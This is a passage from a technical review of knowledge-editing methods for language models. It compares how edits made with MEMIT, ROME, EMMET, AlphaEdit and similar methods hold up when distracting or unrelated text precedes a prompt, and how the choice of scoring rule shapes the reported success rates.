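A prefix that names the original answer does the most harm to every editor on both models, except FT-M on Llama-3, which scores lowest after the original answer's hop words. Naming the original answer cuts MEMIT's success on Llama-3 roughly in half, from 90.9% to 46.4%. The original answer's hop words do the second most harm in most rows. They lower MEMIT's success by 18 points on Llama-3 and about 16 on Mistral, a large drop for a short sentence that mentions neither the subject nor either answer. Words linked to the subject lower it by about half as much.

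Prefixes about the new answer do little harm to MEMIT's scores, but they also raise the unedited model's scores, shown in the first row of each table. After a sentence containing the new answer, such as "soccer", unedited Llama-3 gives that answer 40.1% of the time, presumably because it picks up a word it has just read. MEMIT's slight rise to 93.6% after such a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the edit has held. Hop words for the new answer also raise the unedited model's score, from 1.3% with no prefix to 13.0%, yet they lowered the scores of all five editors on both models, by between 0.8 points (EMMET on Llama-3) and 17.6 points (JEEP on Mistral).

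The scores are less useful for ranking the editors. Park and colleagues searched for the best layers to edit with MEMIT on each model, judging by success with no prefix, general ability and repetition, and chose a single layer for Llama-3. For PMET, JEEP and EMMET, they reused settings published for Llama-2-7B. PMET and JEEP might have done better with a similar search, since their scores fell less than MEMIT's on GPT-J, an older model that many of these editors were first tested on. The original answer's hop words cut MEMIT's score on GPT-J from 92.8% to 69.3%, PMET's from 90.4% to 76.6% and JEEP's from 84.9% to 70.5%.

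The tables omit MEND and IKE because, after 1,000 edits to Llama-3, MEND scored only 1.8% and IKE 0.4% under the 50-token rule, even with no prefix. When Park and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the two answers, MEND scored 51.5% and IKE 68.8%. The main CHED results leave out IKE, the editor that held up best against long passages in Ma and colleagues' single-edit tests. Park and colleagues don't establish why IKE did so badly here, but having to find the right fact among 1,000 may be part of the reason.

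### What the 50-token rule counts as failure

The strict rule catches failures that comparing two probabilities would miss. A model that answers "Amazon" and two sentences later places Tim Cook at Apple has not really kept the edit. But the rule also fails sensible outputs, like the earlier one about Colombia. Another record changes the medieval churchman Guillaume Durand from a bishop to a pope. The edited model called him pope and then explained that the pope is the bishop of Rome. This output failed because it contained the original answer, "bishop".

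The rule can also pass bad outputs. After an edit moved Hannah Point from Antarctica to Europe, one model answered "Europe" and then repeated several times that the next city is Istanbul. This output passes because it contains the new answer and not the original one, so Park and colleagues measure repetition separately.

The first kind of error should be especially common with prefixes that name the original answer. After a sentence about basketball, a model may well mention basketball somewhere in its next 50 tokens, even if it has just said that Michael Jordan plays a different sport. The 46.4% figure therefore probably overstates how often the model's actual answer reverted.

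### Why EMMET's high scores are misleading

EMMET has the best scores on Llama-3. The original answer's hop words lower its success rate by less than four points, and it succeeds 78.0% of the time when the prefix names the original answer. The next table shows how the edits affected the rest of the model. "Neighbours" is the share of questions about similar subjects that the model still answers correctly. "General ability" is the average score on five tests: multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonsenseQA) and academic subjects (MMLU), trivia, coding problems, and LAMBADA, which requires the model to supply the last word of a passage.

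| Editor | Neighbours, Llama-3 | General ability, Llama-3 | Neighbours, Mistral | General ability, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 49.9 | 40.3 | 51.4 |
| MEMIT | 34.7 | 47.1 | 25.9 | 45.8 |
| PMET | 47.5 | 48.5 | 42.7 | 50.1 |
| JEEP | 41.0 | 45.9 | 38.0 | 51.0 |
| EMMET | 14.7 | 7.4 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| FT-M | 36.0 | 16.6 | 39.8 | 43.5 |

After 1,000 EMMET edits, Llama-3 had lost most of its abilities. Its CommonsenseQA score fell from 74.5% to 0.9%, far below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the model was apparently no longer producing usable answers. Its coding score fell from 13.3% to zero. The drop on LAMBADA, from 31.0% to zero, matters most here because that test depends on using earlier parts of the passage, and a model that can hardly use earlier text can hardly be distracted by it. The model still gives the new answers when a prefix is added, but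 this is of little use when it has lost so many other abilities.

Exactness may cause the damage, because an editor that must return 1,000 new values precisely has less freedom to protect the pairs already in the layer. Park and colleagues do not test this explanation. EMMET also had only 0.1% success on zsRE with Llama-3 and 0.0% with Mistral, even without any prefix.

GPT-J is an exception, because EMMET scored well there with only modest damage to the model. It scored 95.3% with no prefix and 79.2% after the original answer's hop words, the best of the five existing editors on both counts. The share of neighbours the model got right fell from 26.1% to 21.8%, and its trivia score fell from 32.7% to 29.7%. The prefix still lowered EMMET's score by 16 points, a drop similar to those of PMET and JEEP.

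FT-M should also be checked for damage to the model's general ability and outputs. On Llama-3, it lost only about 7 points when the prefix named the original answer, far less than MEMIT did, but the edited model's general ability fell to a third of the unedited model's and its outputs became extremely repetitive. Ma and colleagues reported good results for FT-M without this kind of check.

### When the user supplies the sentence

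In the main test, the prefix and the edit prompt form one continuous text. In a chat, the distracting sentence would usually come from the user, so Park and colleagues also put the prefix in the user's turn and started the model's turn with the edit prompt, which the model then continued. In their example, the user mentions liking the design of a new iPhone case, and the model's reply begins "Tim Cook is employed by".

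They ran this test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and checked only the first 10 tokens, which again had to include the new answer and not the original one. The table shows success after the original answer's hop words.

| Editor | Continuous text | User's turn |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| PMET | 66.0 | 54.2 |
| JEEP | 62.6 | 56.7 |
| EMMET | 93.1 | 91.1 |

MEMIT's score fell by 12.6 points when the sentences with the original answer's hop words moved into the user's turn. The same move changed the score by only 4.6 points for the subject's hop words and 3.3 for the new answer's. With the original answer's hop words, the move also lowered MEMIT's average probability for the new answer from 70.6% to 63.9%, so the effect does not come only from how the researchers searched the text.

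They speculate that chat models learn during training to attend closely to what users want, and so give too much weight to a user's passing remark. This may be right, but the format itself accounts for some of the fall, since MEMIT also lost 5 points when an unrelated sentence moved to the user's turn. The exchange is unnatural too, because GPT-4o mini wrote each prefix to flow into the edit prompt, and splitting them leaves a remark followed by an abrupt statement from someone else about Tim Cook's employer. A test in which the user asks a question and the model answers freely would be closer to real use.

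The 10-token results also suggest that the edited model's immediate answer is more reliable than the main table implies, at least when the preceding sentence doesn't come from a user. MEMIT scored 72.7% after the original answer's hop words in the main test, but 86.5% on the same kind of prefix, in continuous text, when only the first 10 tokens counted. If nothing else differed between the tests, then in at least 13.8% of outputs the new answer appeared and the original one came only later. Some of those would be real reversions a sentence or two later, and others would be harmless mentions like the one about the bishop of Rome.

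### Scores for newer editors

*SUIT* contains CHED scores for two later editors, AlphaEdit and SUIT itself. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT and restricts the weight change to directions that should leave stored knowledge untouched, while SUIT restricts the key and value vectors instead. Haewon Park and Yohan Jo worked on both CHED and SUIT, so these scores don't come from an independent group.

| Prefix | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
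|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 75.4 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Original answer | 73.6 | 88.6 | 92.0 |
| New answer | 77.8 | 94.2 | 95.6 |
| Subject hop | 74.1 | 90.4 | 94.3 |
| Original hop | 70.4 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
| New hop | 75.7 | 92.0 | 93.4 |

On average, SUIT scored 93.7%, AlphaEdit 91.0% and MEMIT 74.5%. The paper gives neither the model nor the scoring rule for this test, so its numbers are hard to compare with those of Park and colleagues. Its main experiments make 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, using only facts that the unedited model answered correctly. An edit passes if every token of the new answer is the model's top choice right after the prompt, even if the original answer appears later. Under these conditions and with no prefix, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.2% with MEMIT, 97.3% with AlphaEdit and 99.7% with SUIT. MEMIT's 76.2% is much closer to its CHED average than its baselines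 on the other two main models (92.0% on GPT-J and 83.0% on Qwen2.5), so the CHED test very likely used Llama-3 with the same settings.

If it did, the original answer's hop words lowered SUIT's score by 8.5 points and AlphaEdit's by 9.4. SUIT's lead on CHED would then come mostly from a higher starting score, and only slightly from greater resistance to prefixes. MEMIT's score would have fallen by about 6 points with hop words and by less than 3 with sentences that name the original answer, compared with 44.5 in the main CHED test. A change in the scoring rule is the obvious possible explanation for the difference, but the two papers also edited different layers with MEMIT and used different sets of facts.

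The new editors do less damage than EMMET, but AlphaEdit still does considerable harm. In the same no-prefix experiment, Llama-3 still knew only 31.0% of the neighbouring facts it had known before the edits when edited with AlphaEdit, compared with 74.2% with SUIT and 28.2% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit and SUIT barely changed the model's general ability.

Few other CHED scores appear to have been published. *The Anatomy of an Edit*, from March 2026, tests robustness to context with Ma and colleagues' doubt prompts instead of CHED.

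### What CHED leaves out

The sentences often fit poorly with the text that follows. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade how well each fact follows from its prefix on a scale from 1 to 5, and the mean was 3.4. Prefixes that name the subject scored 4.57, those that name the original answer 3.85, those with the original answer's hop words 3.33, and those with the new answer's hop words 2.80. The grades are for the original facts, so prefixes about the new answer were bound to look out of place. GPT-4o mini also wrote the sentences, so it was not an ideal grader. Park and colleagues argue that an edit should hold whether or not the preceding text is coherent, and say they preferred distracting words to smooth prose. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it makes the success rates a poor guide to how often edits fail in ordinary conversations, where the preceding text usually makes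 sense.

CHED is also limited to hop words one Wikidata relation away from the original answer, and one relation may cover several steps of meaning. For example, Wikidata links "U.S. First Lady" directly to a president, although the connection runs through the office and then through a marriage. Park and colleagues also tried words two relations away but left them out because many were only loosely related. CHED therefore cannot show how quickly the harm fades as the topic moves further from the original answer.

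All of CHED's edits are false, as they are throughout CounterFact, and some of the original answers are false too. One record changes the country of origin of Ronan Keating, an Irish singer, from Australia to Bangladesh. Someone correcting a real model would usually replace an outdated fact with a true one. A small test by Ma and colleagues suggested that true updates may hold up better against a passage with some editing methods, but CHED has no comparable test.

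Every CHED prompt is the beginning of a statement for the model to complete, and the prefix is always a single sentence. CHED has no questions like those in zsRE, where MEMIT scored only 48.7% on Llama-3 with no prefix. It also doesn't put prefixes before questions about neighbouring subjects, so it would not detect if a sentence about soccer led an edited model to call Magic Johnson a soccer player as well.

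## Does unrelated text undo edits, and does a longer prefix do more harm?

Putting a sentence about FIBA before an edited fact about Michael Jordan could weaken the edit because there is now text before the fact, because that text hints at basketball, or because it makes the prompt a dozen or so tokens longer. The 300-word profiles in Ma and colleagues' experiments combine all three. Unrelated text removes the hint but keeps the other two, so it shows how much harm comes from having any text there at all.

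### Long spans of random Wikipedia text

Yan and colleagues tested long unrelated text most directly. They edited Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B one fact at a time, using ROME, MEMIT, EMMET and R-ROME, a revision of ROME meant to stop models from collapsing after many edits in a row. They tested 400 facts from CounterFact and zsRE that the unedited model already knew, adding a random 512-token span of Wikipedia text to each prompt. An edit passed if the new answer was the model's most probable continuation.

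In each cell, the number before the slash is the success rate on the bare prompt, and the number after it is the success rate with the span.

| Editor | Llama-2, CounterFact | Mistral, CounterFact | Qwen2, CounterFact | Llama-2, zsRE | Mistral, zsRE | Qwen2, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 / 89.8 | 99.9 / 94.6 | 99.6 / 94.1 | 92.1 / 68.2 | 97.2 / 77.2 | 98.3 / 76.8 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 / 92.3 | 99.7 / 95.0 | 99.6 / 97.6 | 88.5 / 72.0 | 94.1 / 80.9 | 95.4 / 88.8 |
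| R-ROME | 99.7 / 89.5 | 99.8 / 95.5 | 99.8 / 93.8 | 92.1 / 68.7 | 97.5 / 78.4 | 98.2 / 77.2 |
| EMMET | 99.7 / 83.7 | 99.8 / 92.0 | 99.8 / 96.2 | 86.6 / 52.1 | 95.9 / 52.8 | 94.6 / 75.2 |

On Llama-2 with CounterFact, 512 tokens of random text lowered ROME's success by 10.2 points. Changing the subject's name lowered it much more, to 61.0% when the researchers reworded the subject, as in "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", and to 13.0% when they shuffled its tokens. Rewording is the fairer comparison with random text, since a shuffled name is no longer clearly the same name. It lowered success almost four times as much as the random text did.

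The drop on CounterFact ranges from 2.0 points (MEMIT on Qwen2) to 16.0 (EMMET on Llama-2), and on zsRE from 6.6 to 43.1. One possible reason for the larger drops on zsRE is that its prompts are questions, while CounterFact prompts are sentences to complete. After 512 tokens of encyclopedia prose, a model may not answer a bare question, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with the edit.

EMMET declined the most in four of the six columns. This makes it more likely that its high CHED scores on Llama-3 came from the damage that 1,000 edits did to the model.

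The paper describes the long text as "appended" to the prompt, but the text almost certainly comes before it. Yan and colleagues report that the span changes the subject's key vector. In these models each token draws only on the tokens before it, as Meng and colleagues describe, so text after the subject could not change its key. If the span came after the prompt, the model would also be continuing a random Wikipedia article, and it would be unlikely to name the new answer nine times out of ten.

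These spans are probably somewhat longer than the 300-word profiles that Ma and colleagues put before their prompts. If length or the presence of any text were the main problem, the spans should do at least as much harm as the profiles. The next table compares how many points scores fell with each kind of text. Both studies made single edits to 7B Llama-2 models.

| Text before the prompt | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
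|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's profile | 44.2 | 18.7 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Random 512-token span | 10.2 | 7.0 | 23.9 | 16.5 |

The profile did more than two and a half times as much damage in every column. The studies also differ in that Ma and colleagues used the chat version of the model, did not filter out unknown facts, and looked for the new answer anywhere in the first sentence. That last rule is, if anything, more lenient, so it cannot explain why their scores fell further. Their padding test suggests that unrelated text does less damage, since putting a stranger's profile before the subject's changed ROME's success by only a few points.

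### Unrelated text that was already in CounterFact

The standard tests already included unrelated text, because some of CounterFact's rewordings, like the one about Percy Snow, begin with it. Another, which Park and colleagues print in full, begins with scraps of a Wikipedia page, including "Track listing" and the name of an album category. It continues "Ronan Keating was developed in", although Keating is a singer and the wording doesn't suit a person.

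CounterFact's paraphrase score therefore mixes two changes, new wording and an unrelated opening. Their combined effect depends heavily on the scoring rule. Under the probability rule, ROME scored only 3.6 points lower on the rewordings with GPT-2 XL. Under Park and colleagues' 50-token rule, the rewordings lowered success from 90.9% to 73.2% after 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A sentence containing the original answer's hop word causes about the same loss.

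Park and colleagues do not score the rewordings without the unrelated text, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the 17.7-point loss comes from that text and how much from the new wording. Most of it probably comes from the new wording, since random sentences did little visible harm to MEMIT in their other tests. Some of that wording is as awkward as the line about Ronan Keating. A low paraphrase score is therefore weak evidence that an edit fails on a sensible rewording, and a high score is mild evidence that it survives an unrelated sentence.

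### Random words and random sentences in place of CHED's

CHED's sentences are all about the same length, which makes them well suited to testing the effect of relevance. Park and colleagues ran two controls on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing the hop word with a random word in one and the whole prefix with a random sentence in the other. They scored both with the 10-token rule from their chat test.

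The table shows success rates for the original answer's hop words and their replacements, both when the prefix and the prompt form one continuous text and when the prefix is the user's message.

| Editor | Hop word, plain text | Random word, plain text | Random sentence, plain text | Hop word, user's turn | Random word, user's turn | Random sentence, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.5 | 88.2 | 92.4 | 73.9 | 85.2 | 87.4 |
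| PMET | 66.0 | 69.9 | 71.8 | 54.2 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| JEEP | 62.6 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
| EMMET | 93.1 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 93.3 |

The relevance of the preceding text matters most when that text comes from the user. MEMIT scored 73.9% after a user message containing a hop word, 85.2% when a random word replaced the hop word, and 87.4% after a random sentence. PMET shows nearly the same pattern, with lower scores.

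In plain text, the gaps are smaller, and JEEP and EMMET show no clear gap. Park and colleagues ran the random-sentence control separately for the subject, the original answer and the new answer. A random sentence relates to none of these, so an editor's three scores should agree, but they differ by as much as 3.1 points. JEEP's gap of 1.4 points between hop words and random sentences is well inside that range, and EMMET has no gap. JEEP did slightly better after CHED's sentences about the subject (68.2%) than after random ones (66.2%).

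So the harm from relevance depends on the editing method, but an editor that shows no gap between related and unrelated text is not necessarily robust. EMMET's model had lost most of its ability to use earlier text. JEEP may have the opposite problem, in that any earlier text does harm. Park and colleagues give no 10-token score for the bare prompt, but JEEP scored 73.5% on it under the stricter 50-token rule. An output that passes the 50-token rule can fail the 10-token one only if the new answer comes late. Yet after random sentences, JEEP's 10-token scores were between 64.0% and 66.2%. Unless JEEP's answers often come late, an unrelated sentence lowered its score by at least 7 points. The same reasoning gives a loss of at least 4 points for PMET and none for MEMIT.

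Park and colleagues conclude that the hop word does more damage than the sentence around it. This fits the results in the user's turn, where swapping only that word restored 11.3 of the 13.5 points that MEMIT had lost relative to random sentences. It fits the plain-text results less well, since the swap restored 1.7 of 5.9 points there. The average probability of the new answer followed a similar pattern in plain text. With MEMIT, it was 70.6% after hop words, 70.0% after random words and 78.0% after random sentences.

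The plain-text result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a hop word alone does about as much harm as its full sentence. Both can hold if either the hop word or the rest of its sentence is enough to cue the original answer. "FIBA" alone suggests basketball, and a sentence about international competitions and fair play among teams still suggests sport when another word replaces "FIBA". Replacing the whole sentence with a random one removes both cues.

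### Does length matter on its own?

No published experiment seems to have varied the length of a prefix on an edited model while keeping its relevance the same. Studies with long prefixes and studies with short ones also differ in their models, editors, number of edits and scoring rules, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of length.

Comparing lone hop words with full sentences comes closest to isolating the effect of length, because both versions contain the same hop word. Success barely changed between the hop words, which average about 3 tokens, and the sentences, which have about 14. But 14 tokens is still very short, and the sentences add hints beyond the hop word.

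The results for random spans limit how much of the harm can be due to length. These spans are about fifty times longer than any of the texts over which ROME averages its key, but they lower ROME's score on CounterFact by at most 10.2 points with any of the three models. No comparable results exist for prefixes of several thousand tokens, an ordinary length for a pasted report or a long chat.

*DocMEdit* (2025) sorts its results by the length of the document that the model has to edit. For documents of length 512 to 1,024, only IKE and SKEME, the two methods that retrieve the new facts and put them in the prompt, were effective. Almost every method failed on longer documents, while fine-tuning and MEMIT made the model worse. Producing a corrected document is a much larger task than naming one answer after a passage, so these failures do not show that a long prefix reverses an edit.

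Removing text can also break an edit. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studies edits that teach a model a whole passage by training it to predict each next token. Later questions about a fact in the passage usually omit the text that came before it. Without that text, the probability of the right answer was lower for facts that came later in the passage, which the paper attributes to the longer stretch of missing text. Putting the text back restored the probability almost completely. Length therefore mattered there because the text at the time of the question differed from the text at the time of the edit. If the same holds for ROME and MEMIT, a long prefix could be harmful because the edit was computed without one, and including long prefixes during editing would reduce the harm. That would fit the partial recovery that Ma and colleagues saw when they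 gave ROME longer passages to average over.

### Unedited models also change their answers

Some of this instability has nothing to do with editing. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text before benchmark questions and asked unedited models to answer them. The text consisted of random strings of 3 to 8 letters, with recognisable English filtered out, so it could not hint at any answer. They tested each question with ten such texts, each 10,000 tokens long, and with no preceding text, and drew 20 answers per question in each condition.

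For question i, let sᵢ₀ be the probability of a correct answer with nothing in front, and sᵢⱼ the probability after irrelevant text j. With M texts and N questions, the average change for one question and the model's overall instability are:

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

Instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Taking the absolute value stops gains on some questions from cancelling losses on others. A separate measure gives the average fall among the tenth of questions with the largest falls. Both measures can be above zero by chance alone, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated this chance effect by resampling the answers given without any text, and subtracted it.

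SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is the most relevant of the four benchmarks. The table shows results for five of the eight models, with all values except accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy with no text (%) | Average change | Instability | Fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
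| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

Mistral Large 3 lost less than 2 points overall, but its chance of a right answer fell by about half on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Improvements on other questions offset most of this drop in the average. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with no correlation on average.

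Zhang and colleagues did vary length, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU academic test. Even 10 tokens of invented words changed some answers, and longer text generally changed more, up to a point that depended on the model. The fall in GPT-5.4's worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also affected which questions the models did worse on. The changes after 10 tokens correlated fairly well with those after 100 (0.59 for GPT-5.4 and 0.54 for GPT-5.5), but only weakly with those after 10,000 (0.08 and 0.24). If edited models behave in the same way, whether an edit survives a 14-token sentence may be a poor predictor of whether it survives a long document.

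On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 was least stable when the irrelevant text was a conversation in which it had answered other questions from the same benchmark. This resembles the chat setting where MEMIT's edits did worst, although the earlier questions in Zhang and colleagues' test were unrelated to the one being scored.

These results also suggest why unrelated text lowers edit scores but barely changes the accuracy of unedited models. An unedited model that gets half its answers right can gain on some questions and lose on others. After a ROME edit, nearly every test prompt already gives the new answer, so a changed answer almost always lowers the score. A fall of a few points could therefore come from ordinary instability and not from a weakness specific to the edit.

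The models closest in size to those in editing experiments are not especially stable either. On MMLU, the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.5 points on average after irrelevant text, with an instability of 6.3 points and a fall of 21.3 points in its worst tenth. Yan and colleagues tested facts that the unedited models already answered correctly, so they could have checked for this effect by giving those models the same random spans and counting the lost answers. They report no such score, so some of ROME's 10.2 points may reflect how Llama-2 handles long irrelevant text rather than how ROME stores a fact.

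## When an edit fails after a prefix, has the original answer really come back?

The tests so far mostly count how often an edited model stops giving the new answer, not what it answers instead. If a model edited to say that Tim Cook works at Amazon stops saying so, it may say Apple again, say Microsoft, repeat a company name it has just read, or name no employer. Only the Apple answer is a reversion, and only if the model gave it before the edit. Ma and colleagues point out that a reversion could expose information that should stay private, whereas a wrong third answer would not.

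### Failures that gave neither answer

When the subject's profile came before a zsRE question, ROME's success on Llama-2-7B-chat fell by 75 points to 20.9%, but only 19.7% of the outputs contained the original answer recorded in zsRE. At least 59.4% therefore contained neither the edited answer nor the original, and at most a quarter of the failures returned to the original. MEMIT's results on the same test are similar, with at least 47.4% of outputs containing neither answer.

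Ma and colleagues don't sort the remaining outputs. Some may name a wrong third answer, some may give the original answer in words that string matching would miss, and many may not answer the question at all. After an invented dialogue, the model edited with ROME gave zsRE's original answer to only 0.8% of direct questions. When a fill-in-the-blank sentence followed the same dialogues, it gave the original answer 14.5% of the time and the new one 13.1%. The fill-in-the-blank prompt includes a worked example with a one-word answer, which shows the model what kind of reply to give. This makes it more likely that the low figure for direct questions comes from conversational first sentences rather than from lost facts.

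The comparison is imperfect because another model wrote each fill-in-the-blank sentence around the original answer, which the researchers then blanked out, so the rest of the sentence may still hint at it. Even so, a reversion rate of 0.8% is poor evidence that the old fact is gone.

The matching rule can also miss a reversion, because Ma and colleagues ignore any text after words such as "not" when they look for the original answer. As they describe the rule, "It is not Russian but Persian" would count as a success because it contains the new answer, "Russian", and would not count as a reversion because the original answer, "Persian", comes after "not". They don't report how often the edited models wrote such sentences.

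### How much depends on the scoring rule

Researchers have scored edits in at least four ways. The table shows how each method scores two possible outputs after an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon.

| Rule | The edit passes if | Output: "Microsoft" | Output: "Amazon", then "Apple" two sentences later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability comparison | "Amazon" is more probable than "Apple" | Can pass | Passes |
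| Top choice, token by token | Each token of "Amazon" is the model's first choice | Fails | Passes |
| First sentence | The first sentence contains "Amazon" | Fails | Passes |
| 50 tokens | "Amazon" appears and "Apple" does not | Fails | Fails |

The last three rules count both "Microsoft" and "Apple" as failures, so a drop in success under any of them doesn't show which one the model said. Ma and colleagues can tell these cases apart only because they count the original answer separately. A model can pass the probability comparison without being likely to say either of the answers being compared.

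That weakness shows up in badly damaged models. After 1,000 MEND edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never produced the new answer, yet when Park and colleagues compared probabilities, it scored close to 50%, the level expected by chance, on edit prompts, rewordings and neighbouring subjects. EMMET also failed almost completely on zsRE under the 50-token rule, but scored 57.7% on Llama-3 and 49.9% on Mistral under the older scoring.

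The choice of rule can even reverse a ranking. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, scored the same edits in several ways, making 16 edits at a time to GPT-J. They compared MEMIT with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, and with two editors that put the new facts in the prompt. On CounterFact, MEMIT came first of the four under the probability comparison, with 86.6%. It came last under the token-by-token rule, with 31.2%, and third when they searched 20 generated tokens for the right answer, with 46.2%. (They write that it came last under both of these rules, but their figures put LoRA lower on the generated text.) The scores seem to pool every kind of CounterFact prompt, including those about neighbours, since the unedited model scored 61.4% under the probability comparison. They are therefore not edit success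 rates, but MEMIT still ranked highest under the rule used for its best-known results.

The token-by-token rule usually relies on teacher forcing, where the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before checking the next one. In ordinary use, a model continues from its own tokens, so one wrong token can spoil the rest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that removing teacher forcing lowered the scores of every method tested, especially the weaker ones. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE questions with no prefix. Besides AlphaEdit, they tested RLEdit and UltraEdit, which, like MEND, learn to turn an edit request into a weight change.

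| Editor | Exact match with teacher forcing | Exact match without it | Another language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

The gap between rules reaches 35 points for RLEdit, as large as many of the drops that prefixes cause. Teacher forcing should matter much less on CounterFact, where 20,534 of 20,877 records have single-token answers under Llama-3's tokenizer (Park and Jo, 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*).

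### Late mentions of the original answer

Under CHED's 50-token rule, an output can also fail because of text that comes long after the model has answered. This may be why MEMIT scored 72.7% after the original answer's hop words under this rule and 86.5% when only 10 tokens counted. That explanation is an inference, since Park and colleagues don't report scoring the same outputs both ways, and separate runs can differ for other reasons. Their other scores make it more plausible. The next table shows how many points each editor loses on Llama-3 between its 10-token and 50-token scores.

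| Editor | Subject's hop words | Original answer's hop words | New answer's hop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 7.4 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| PMET | 4.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| JEEP | 3.0 | 6.6 | −2.6 |
| EMMET | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

With all four editors, the loss is largest when the prefix concerns the original answer, which is consistent with late mentions of that answer causing the loss. JEEP's negative figure could mean that it sometimes gives the new answer only after the tenth token, or just that the two runs differed.

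Park and colleagues give more examples of late mentions like the harmless ones about Colombia and the bishop of Rome. After an edit that changed the mother tongue of the French actor Jalil Lespert from French to Dutch, the model answered "Dutch" and added that he has a good understanding of French and German. An edited model that moved the broadcaster Greta Van Susteren from CNN to the BBC called her a former BBC anchor and CNN host. Neither output reverses the edit, but both count as failures. A third output, also counted as a failure, is harder to defend because it says the Spanish city of Melilla is part of Europe, as the edit required, and then locates it in the northernmost part of Africa.

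The prompts printed with these examples have no prefix, so some of the edits that CHED counts as failures at baseline are of this harmless kind. Subtracting the baseline should therefore remove part of the error, but not all of it if prefixes about the original answer make late mentions more common, as the table suggests.

String matching can also produce false matches. Pohl and colleagues rated outputs for 200 examples by hand and found that false matches started to increase beyond about 30 tokens. One prompt asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament, but the output passed because it gave Rome as his birthplace. A search for the original answer in a 50-token output could produce the same kind of false match. Even at 24 tokens, exact matching agreed with the human raters on only 88%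 to 92% of examples, depending on the dataset.

### The answer may come from the prefix

When the prefix names the original answer, an edited model can give that answer by copying it from the prefix. Park and colleagues' scores for unedited models give a rough idea of how common this is. Unedited Llama-3 can't be recalling the new answer, which is false, yet it gives that answer 40.1% of the time after a sentence that names it, compared with 1.3% with no prefix.

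The table compares this rise in the unedited models with the fall in MEMIT's success when the prefix is about the original answer instead. All figures are in percentage points and use the 50-token rule.

| Model | Unedited, prefix names new answer | MEMIT, prefix names original answer | Unedited, new answer's hop words | MEMIT, original answer's hop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | +38.8 | −44.5 | +11.7 | −18.2 |
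| Mistral | +31.6 | −36.0 | +10.7 | −15.5 |
| GPT-J | +37.2 | −43.9 | +9.7 | −23.5 |

On every model, the fall after a prefix that names the original answer is only 4 to 7 points larger than the rise that copying alone produces, so copying could explain most of the fall without any old memory returning. The comparison is rough because the copied word competes with a genuine fact in the unedited model but an installed one in the edited model, and because MEMIT's falls also include late mentions and third answers. Still, a 46.4% success rate after a prefix like "He started playing basketball in high school" is weak evidence that the model has recovered a fact about Michael Jordan.

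More of the effect of hop words remains unexplained, particularly on GPT-J, but some of it may not involve the edited fact. A sentence about football makes unedited models more likely to answer "soccer" for Michael Jordan, and a sentence about FIBA may similarly make "basketball" a more likely answer for almost anyone. A user sees the same result either way, but the cause matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the edit left the original fact in the weights.

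Gu and colleagues run into the same difficulty with a test meant to expose old memories. They record the unedited model's answer to a question, edit the model, and then ask it to choose between that answer, the new one and, in one version, an "uncertain" option. In one example, the edited model writes "DC Universe" when it answers freely but chooses "New Gods", its old answer, from the list. They find that edited models choose the new answer much less often than ordinary scores would suggest, and conclude that editing often changes what a model writes without replacing what it has stored.

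However, the list includes the original answer, which may prompt the model to copy it. When no options were listed, a model edited with RLEdit gave the new answer a log-probability 8.17 higher on average than the old one. If the logarithm is natural, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable. Yet this preference did not hold when the model had to choose from the list. The old fact may have survived the edit, or seeing the old answer written out may have been enough to make the model choose it.

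The same study also has more direct evidence about copying. Gu and colleagues gave edited models passages that argued for a false answer different from both the original and the new one, and they report that such passages easily suppress the edit. A passage can therefore make an edit fail without bringing back the original answer. Unlike CHED's sentences, though, these passages directly contradict the edit.

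### What the model knew before the edit

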